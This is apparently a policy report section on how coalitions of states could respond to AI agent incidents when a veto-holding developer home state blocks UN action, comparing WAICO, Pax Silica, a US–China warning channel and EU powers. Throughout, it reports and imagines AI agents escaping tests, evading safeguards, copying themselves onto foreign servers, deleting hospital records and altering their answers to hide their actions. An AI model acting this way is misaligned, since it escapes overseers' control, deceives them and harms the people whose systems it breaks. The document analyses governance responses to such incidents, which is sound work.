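The panel's main weakness is that companies don't have to give it the records it asks for. The Assembly's archive for Syria could collect evidence from refugees, activists and cooperative governments even while Syria kept the archive's staff out. But much of the evidence about an AI agent, including the instructions it received and the steps it took, may exist only on the developer's computers.

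## 2025 and 2026: Groups of states organise on AI outside the Council

An AI developer's home state is best placed to get the developer's records, and most frontier AI developers are based in the United States or China. Both countries, and dozens of others, have formed groups on AI outside the Security Council.

| Group | Founding text | Permanent members in it | What it could do in an incident today |
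|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety and security institutes, 2024 | Non-binding statement | France, United Kingdom, United States | Compare tests of a model, if the developer gives access |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Non-binding declaration | United Kingdom, United States; the EU has also joined | Coordinate controls on chips and minerals |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Treaty | China, Russia | Bring its members together |
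| Leaders' call on frontier AI, 2026 | Non-binding statement | None | Issue another statement |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Matching announcements | China, United States | Warn the other government, once the channel works |
| UK–Norway cooperation, 2026 | Non-binding statement | United Kingdom | Share knowledge of AI risks and cyber defence |

None of these groups followed a veto. The leaders' call is the closest to a response to an expected one, because its signatories want common standards and verification, which the United States would almost certainly stop the Council from imposing. Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization would probably exist even if the Council agreed about AI safety, because the United States wants secure supplies of chips and minerals, and China wants more influence over how other countries adopt and govern AI.

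### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Council's meeting on frontier AI, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement in New York. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

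- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before releasing them, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

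Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also signed. No permanent member of the Council signed, not even France, which had called that week's Council meeting. Other leaders may still add their names.

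A capability threshold is a level of ability that tests can measure, such as being able to break into well-defended computers without human help. An institution could convene states when a model crosses such a threshold, before anyone is harmed, much as NATO members can consult under Article 4 before an attack. But someone must first establish that the model has crossed it. If only the developer and its home state can test the model, they control whether the other states meet.

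A model can also cause serious harm without crossing any threshold, for instance if a company gives a fairly ordinary agent access to a power grid. The institution would therefore need a second trigger, for incidents. The leaders asked governments and regional organisations for shared incident reports, but did not connect this demand to the proposed institution.

The General Assembly could create such an institution without risking a veto, as it did with its scientific panel, or willing states could found one by treaty. Verification would be harder because inspectors would need access to companies in countries that had not agreed to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same problem with nuclear sites.

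The signatories made modest requests. They did not ask for a slowdown in AI development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (2026) points out, although several company leaders had called for one that month. One likely reason is that the signatories rely on other countries' AI. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that even Germany's access to advanced systems depends on the "whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

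The call's one political strength is the variety of states behind it. They include close American allies as well as Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which have also signed up to China's new AI organisation. This mix should give the call more weight than you would expect from their AI industries.

### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents when he met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before a summit between their presidents. According to VietNamNet, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT, officials were worried about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

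Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their talks in Washington on 25 September. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called AI "Super Intelligence", the term Trump now prefers, and promised the next round of the dialogue "by November 2026", while China said "in November".

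Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would operate or which agencies would use it. Trump said he and Xi had spent fairly little time on AI, and had mostly discussed his new name for it. He also said he would not share American advances with China, because the United States was so far ahead.

Suppose AI agents from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers during a test. American officials would need to know whom to call at night, and the Chinese official who answered would need the authority to make the company shut its system down. The two governments have agreed to talk in such a case but have not published any of these arrangements.

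In a speech reported on 11 November in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no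 written statement from the talks included this agreement. By early December there was no public sign that the separate round of the AI dialogue due in November had met, or that anyone had used the channel.

Distrust between the two governments could easily stall the work. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But both governments have reason to want warnings. Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that the Chinese company Tencent was among the developers whose agents had broken into computers at their own companies, other firms or governments.

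Even a working channel would have two limits. A government can pass on only what it knows, and its developers may be slow to tell it. Other countries are also not part of the agreement. If OpenAI's agents entered another Australian government website, the agreement would not require either the American or the Chinese government to tell Australia.

The channel does not get around a veto, since both of its members have one. But these two governments can give orders to most frontier developers, so the channel could do something that larger groups cannot.

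### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

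The first signatories included China, Russia, Algeria, Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Serbia and South Africa, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. None belongs to the G7 or the EU (The Business Times' *Waico*). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), and by November there were 38 founding members.

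China was the first of them to approve the treaty, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. Delegates held the organisation's first summit in Beijing that month.

WAICO's planned work is mostly about development. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the organisation will help members exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and training, and use AI in industry and medicine. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed building capacity in poorer countries (La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*). Neither description includes a system for reporting or investigating incidents.

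At the Beijing summit, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and called for fair, affordable access to computing power and models. They also condemned American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Members might add a safety role later, but they seem more interested in access to the technology.

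If a Chinese developer caused an incident, WAICO would give the affected members a place to raise it with the Chinese government. Many of them would find it awkward to press China hard, because it has financed AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Cameroon, Kenya, Senegal and Zambia, all founding members, are among the largest recipients. In an incident involving an American developer, WAICO could condemn the company but could not obtain its records.

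China presents WAICO as open to everyone. Before the Shenzhen summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* (2026)). American membership would give WAICO far more reach in an incident, but it's very unlikely while Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) names the first signatories as Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The magazine argues that the real aim is to take control of AI infrastructure away from American adversaries, chiefly China, which refines about 80 per cent of the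 world's rare earths. Jacob Helberg, the US official who created the group, has said he wants a lead too large for any competitor to overcome.

Ten more participants joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, including Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes one of the first projects, a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities to track and speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals. The United States has also announced a $250 million fund and is planning a large industrial zone in the Philippines.

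On 15 November the seven founders and three other participants, India, Qatar and the UAE, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration.

 

Kazakhstan, the EU and the EU's member states did not sign. The ten governments agreed to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on the security and resilience of AI. That group is the closest Pax Silica has to a forum for AI incidents, but the declaration is mainly about keeping sensitive technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands.

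Like COCOM, Pax Silica brings together countries that make goods their main rival wants. The group could help in an incident involving a Chinese developer, because its members could agree to withhold chips or equipment. It would help little against an American developer, because the United States leads the group and no other member could make it act.

### Kazakhstan in both blocs

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai. Broadband Breakfast's *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes what Kazakhstan gains from each side. The country has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chipmaker Nvidia, and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev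 also signed the leaders' call.

The US government wants countries to choose between Pax Silica and China's framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported in August on a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed Pax Silica or a related statement on AI opportunities. In the draft, the US warned them that they could not also join China's framework. By October the State Department was saying publicly that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for the technology.

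Several governments are resisting the choice between Pax Silica and WAICO. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, says it is considering joining WAICO. Mari Pangestu, an Indonesian economic official, said her country should be able to belong to both and choose the best system.

The warning could also make an incident harder to handle. A country with ties to both blocs might carry messages or host investigators acceptable to both sides, but it is less likely to build those ties if it would lose access to American chips as a result. The State Department's wording is vague enough to cover the kind of international institution the leaders proposed, although American officials have not applied it that way.

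### Testing institutes and the UK–Norway statement

Governments began to build a more technical network before the 2026 incidents. In November 2024, officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not a founding member. The institutes are mostly government bodies that study and test advanced models, and some now use "security" in their names instead of "safety". They have run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model.

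After an incident, the institutes could try to reproduce what an agent did and check the developer's explanation. They would need the model and its records, which the network cannot demand. The American institute is best placed to get them, but it belongs to the government most opposed to international control. Tanner and colleagues report that the institute agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models before release, and that it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A presidential order that June also invited developers to give the US government up to 30 days of early access, but ruled out mandatory licences.

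On 12 November 2026, Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway will share good practice on security and testing, as well as knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two governments will also look for ways their international initiatives can support each other. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations and contains no promise to report incidents.

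It does connect Britain to one of the two countries behind the leaders' call, which Britain had not signed. Britain may also soon have more to share. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Around the same time, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

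### Plans for 2027

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that Britain would lead work towards a global agreement on AI, which it could pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York in May 2027. Switzerland plans to host an AI summit in Geneva that June, part of a series of international meetings that Britain began in 2023.

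The G20 could bring the United States and China into the same discussion as several signatories of the leaders' call. But all five permanent members of the Council take part, and the G20 works by consensus, so any of them could block an agreement there too.

A smaller proposal might have a better chance. Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and suggests a new international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on those that govern global finance. One example is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. The board has no treaty, and national regulators decide whether to apply its standards. An AI version could define what counts as an incident and set a deadline for developers to report it, but each developer's home state would have to enforce those standards.

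## Responding to an AI incident when the developer's home state can veto

Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident, but governments also need to know which incidents call for a response from several countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting incidents into three groups. Assessors "escalate" an incident that requires international coordination, send an "alert" about one where other governments could benefit from information or help, and "discard" the rest.

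Assessors apply the criteria in order. They discard an incident if AI did not help cause it, or if it belongs to an excluded field such as military operations. They then look for three events that justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, have left the developer's control
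- the developer has lost control of the system itself

If none of these has happened, assessors group the incident with others that share its cause and rate the harm from one to five. They escalate the case if the harm is rated four or five and is spreading across borders. They also check for permanent damage that affects other countries, and for near misses that expose a flaw in other systems.

The World Health Organization already treats a few diseases this way. Even a single case of smallpox requires a report. AI laws mostly require a report only after harm occurs. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer would see the theft but probably not the damage, which would happen on other people's computers. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger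 an international response?*, warn that by the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for alerts and three for neither. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had an obvious role. They worked less well for gradual harm, such as the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For gradual harm, the paper suggests watching for an abnormal rise above a baseline. Ten cases are a small test, and other assessors might have sorted them differently.

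The loss-of-control trigger may also go off too often. California says in a lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If governments treated every one as an international emergency, they would soon stop paying attention. They could instead limit the trigger to agents that have reached someone else's systems.

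They would also have to decide who applies the criteria. A home state that wants to avoid an inquiry will say the incident does not qualify. A coalition would do better to let any affected member call a meeting, as any NATO ally can under Article 4.

### One incident, five tasks

Imagine that over one weekend AI agents delete patient records at hospitals in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Kenya, and copy themselves onto rented servers in Ireland and Singapore. The six governments want an international inquiry, but a permanent member blocks it in the Security Council. The six then form a coalition with partners, including the rest of the EU.

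The coalition must warn other possible victims, attribute the incident, contain the agents, restrict the developer or its model, and compensate the hospitals. The table gives a judgement on each of these five tasks in three versions of the incident.

| Task | American developer, inquiry refused | Chinese developer, public weights | Washington and Beijing settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Alone, but perhaps late | Alone | Alone, but without knowing the cause |
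| Attribute | Needs the home state, unless the EU obtains the records | Alone for the model; may be unable to find who ran it | Needs one of the two governments |
| Contain | Alone on members' soil; otherwise needs the home state | Alone on members' soil; cannot recall copies | Needs both governments |
| Restrict | Alone, in members' markets | Can slow later models; cannot withdraw this one | Alone, in members' markets |
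| Compensate | Can record claims alone; needs American courts for most of the money | Can record claims alone; probably cannot collect | Can record claims alone; needs the home state for payment |

### An American developer whose government refuses an inquiry

Suppose the agents escaped from a test at an American company, and the US government says it will investigate alone. The coalition can still issue warnings based on the hospitals' records, just as UN observers watched the Balkan borders from the Greek side. The warnings will come late if the developer noticed the escape first and kept quiet.

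Without the developer's records, which the US government can demand, the coalition has only the victims' evidence, much like the UN committee on Hungary. The EU might obtain more, because its law lets it demand documents from companies that sell AI models in the EU.

Ireland and Singapore can order data centres on their soil to disconnect the infected servers. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative have similar power over ships in their own ports. The coalition needs American consent to stop copies running in American data centres, much as it would need another country's consent to stop a ship flying that country's flag on the high seas.

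The coalition can also keep the company's models out of its own markets. The oil price cap works similarly, through services that the participating countries control. Neither measure stops the target from operating elsewhere, and the company could keep developing the same system in the United States.

The coalition can start recording compensation claims immediately, as the Council of Europe did for Ukraine. The hospitals can enforce a German court's judgment against the company's assets in Germany, but they would probably have to go to American courts to collect more.

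Those courts may help even if the White House will not. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He had subpoenaed the company in September. In his complaint, he says that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A group of attorneys general from several states has also demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

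California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, though courts can also count violations by the number of customers a company misled. The orders California is requesting to change OpenAI's practices matter more, because safer testing there would also protect a hospital in Kenya. But Kenya has no say in the case, and Bonta could settle it on terms that leave out foreign victims. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) notes that President Donald Trump has also tried to stop US states from regulating AI.

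### A Chinese model that anyone can download

Now suppose the agents run on a Chinese company's model with public weights. Many Chinese models have public weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. An unidentified user has downloaded the model, removed its safeguards and set it loose.

Warning is easier here because government laboratories can download the same model, reproduce the attack and tell hospitals what to look for. They don't need Beijing's help to do this, just as the United States didn't need Moscow's help when one of its planes collected dust from the first Soviet atomic test.

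They can probably also show which model it was, but that is weak evidence of who ran it, because anyone can get these weights, whereas few people outside Syria's government could have had the sarin used in Khan Shaykhun. Whoever ran the model may not even be in the developer's country. In one of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues tested, a group linked to China used Claude, an American model, for an espionage campaign.

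The coalition can remove the agents from its own networks, but no government, including China's, can recall the copies. COCOM could not recall the milling machines from Leningrad either, though unlike the agents, the machines could not copy themselves.

Banning the model would do little to stop a criminal who already has it. The coalition could follow COCOM's example and withhold chips from the company, which might delay its next model. Compensation looks like the least promising option, because the company may own little abroad and would argue that it owes nothing for a crime someone else committed. By contrast, Ukraine's supporters knew that Russia owed compensation, and much of the money was already in Belgium.

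### A private settlement

In the third version, the United States and China use their new incident channel. They exchange the developer's findings, agree on a fix and announce that the matter is closed. An American and a Soviet diplomat negotiated the end of the Berlin blockade in a similar way, after the Council's neutral members had failed to settle it.

This might be the best outcome for containment. The two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The hospitals would benefit, but would have had no influence over the settlement.

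The coalition could publish warnings from its own evidence, as eleven governments have done about North Korea. But it would need the developer's records to learn why the agents escaped, and both governments now have a reason to keep those records secret. It might have to hope for a whistleblower like the former employee who exposed Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union.

Members could also set stricter rules for their own markets, much as the landmine ban binds only the countries that joined it. The two powers might settle each other's compensation claims and leave Kenya's unsettled. Similarly, an American draft peace plan for Ukraine offered an amnesty that would have undercut a tribunal backed by other countries.

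### How much leverage the coalition has

The EU has the clearest legal power. Under *Article 101* of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days' sales. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with sales below €500 million.

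A company also risks this fine if it withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model, so the law could help with attribution. Under *Article 92*, European Commission officials can evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, they can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing the European market would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine. But the company has a right to be heard first and can then go to court, so the hospitals are unlikely to get quick results.

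The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The investigations would concern the AI agents that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. In October the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, and in early December it was still assessing their replies.

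However, the AI Act exempts research. Legal experts doubt that the law covers incidents during tests, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If it loses that argument, its strongest power would not apply to the American escape imagined above.

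Several likely coalition members are also home to companies that AI chip production depends on. Making the chips can take more than a thousand steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only one to three companies can do the work at many points in the supply chain, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and other Japanese firms make the light-sensitive coatings. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea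 make much of the fast memory used with them.

Together, these suppliers could badly damage any AI industry. But their governments seem very unlikely to use this power against the United States, which helps defend all four and is home to some of the suppliers' largest customers. They have been more willing to restrict sales to China, usually under American pressure. Even then, restrictions work slowly because chips already installed keep working.

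A government can respond more quickly by ordering a data centre on its territory to disconnect a server or preserve its logs, even if an American company owns the building. The coalition's members have far less computing power than the two leading countries, but this hardly matters if the agents have copied themselves onto machines in a member country, for example in Dublin.

American chip controls show what stronger pressure might achieve. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot normally puts out a major release every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses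 all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship model could slip to mid-2027.

These figures are a forecast from an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. American companies have also contributed to the delays by making it harder to train models on their systems' answers. The controls may also become less effective. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that they could make China less dependent on foreign suppliers over time.

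The coalition could not count on these controls in any case, because Washington sets them. It would have some influence of its own if Moonshot rented more computing power in Europe, where the company has been looking.

### Retaliation and lost access

The developer's home state could retaliate against any of these measures. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the planned investigations could raise tensions. China restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025 and could do so again.

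The home state could also cut off access to the AI itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how customers lost access to American frontier models in June 2026, including through the big cloud platforms, before exemptions restored it for trusted partners. Attackers still had tools that were nearly as good. A hospital network that lost its best defensive software during an attack would be worse off than before its government joined the coalition. Public models, like the Chinese one that Hugging Face used, reduce this danger.

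Members therefore need to agree beforehand on how to share these losses, because in the bargaining model discussed earlier, a threat works only if the veto-holder believes it. A home state that expects Germany to give in after a week without its usual AI services has little reason to open the developer's files.

### Five rival plans

Some researchers want countries without frontier developers to organise on their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that these countries cannot regulate models where companies create them, but can use their markets and regulators to influence how companies deploy the models and what the companies must prove. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, proposes that the EU lead a group that pools research and supercomputers. It concedes that most middle powers, such as Japan and India,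 currently have little interest in regulating AI together.

That is a serious objection to joint rules, but a much weaker one to joint action in an emergency. Governments can share attack records or shut down servers without agreeing on how to regulate AI. The coalition would find it harder to restrict the developer, because members that depend on its models would want exemptions.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a coalition of democracies. Its members would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and deny chips to adversaries. At home, governments could block models that fail independent tests. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes the domestic half of the plan. He objects that the international half would not let anyone see what happens inside the countries left out, and that it treats poorer countries only as recipients of benefits.

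COCOM's record supports Amodei's plan up to a point, since a closed group slowed Soviet computing without inspecting Soviet factories. But his coalition would almost certainly need the United States as its leading member, so it could put real pressure on a Chinese developer but very little on an American one. Amodei's company would also gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, which is a reason to examine the plan carefully, though not to dismiss it.

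A deal between the United States and China would have the most power behind it, but Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the two countries would accept an enforceable one. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential weights and training methods.

Supporters can answer that even hostile governments can arrange to warn each other, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Other countries, such as Kenya, have a stronger objection, which is that the two governments have not promised to pass warnings on to them.

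Belfield proposes an international agency that would eventually include every country. It would check national AI rules, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that a chip was being used for an undeclared training run. Ryan also favours a broad body and wants the General Assembly to start work on verification.

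Threatening to withhold chips would work on countries that import them, but much less well on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's chips. Belfield was writing in September 2024, before Trump returned to office, and even then expected the agency to take years or decades to build. He argues that governments can build it in stages, beginning with their testing institutes. The IAEA also began with a small group, but it has never been able to make a permanent member of the Security Council accept inspections.

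Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House, assume governments will agree on little until a crisis forces them to. They want diplomats to draft agreements now, with a fixed core and optional parts for different kinds of crisis. Crossing an agreed "red line" would activate the agreements. They model this on the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limited a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft of the amendment had existed for years before enough governments were ready to adopt it.

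They acknowledge that a draft does not make governments willing to sign it. Their own history of crises also gives reason for doubt. The 2008 financial crisis led to cooperation partly because it hurt all the major powers and because central banks already had the authority to act. Covid-19 led to much less cooperation because governments argued about its origins and blamed one another. An attack by one country's AI agents on another country's hospitals looks more like Covid-19. Still, drafting takes little effort and does not require the home state's permission.

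*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments each file a plan stating what they would do in a given emergency. A public authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies may resist because a written plan limits their freedom later, so Mengesha suggests making them post a bond that they lose if they fail to act. A coalition could start with its own ministries and data centres, which would not need this incentive.

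### Where the comparison with history fails

The older bodies had more time to act than an AI incident may allow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted between two and a half and five days, depending on the account. The General Assembly can meet within a day, but investigators took years to name some of the attackers in Syria. Mengesha argues that AI leaves institutions too little time to learn from one disaster to the next, the way nuclear and health agencies did. Engineers on duty will be the ones to contain an attack, so governments must give them authority in advance. A data centre's home government could also agree that failing to answer a request within two hours counts as consent, as Liberia and Panama did for ships.

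NATO, COCOM and the investigators in Syria dealt mostly with governments. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private companies decide what AI to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, although states keep great power over markets and infrastructure. This partly helps a coalition, because a company has foreign customers and property and has no vote in the Security Council.

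A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, so the coalition cannot lawfully take countermeasures against the United States just because an American developer lost control of an AI system. It would have to show that the government itself broke an international obligation. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A formal warning to the home state might therefore strengthen the coalition's legal case, since a government that then did nothing could no longer claim that it did not know of the danger.

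The biggest weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AI models are easy to copy. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a door, but a stolen or published model can spread to a thousand places within a day. Belfield proposes monitoring chips instead, because the largest models need huge, visible data centres. This works for training a new frontier model, but an existing one can run on far less equipment. He acknowledges that his case also depends on progress continuing to require ever more computing power. For the most serious incidents, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists shutting down networks, denying computing power and coordinating internationally. These measures would also disrupt the coalition's own hospitals.

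Evidence of an AI incident may also be harder to trust. Logs are easier to forge than bomb craters, and the agents in the summer's incidents had altered their answers to hide what they did. Some operations leave no record with any developer. Gomez and colleagues describe Russian influence campaigns that only intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered. A coalition that relied on secret intelligence would face the same disbelief as the coalition that invaded Iraq.

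In other ways the evidence could be better than anything the investigators in Syria had. A developer's records may show every step an agent took. If the model can be downloaded, a sceptical government can rerun the attack on its own machines.
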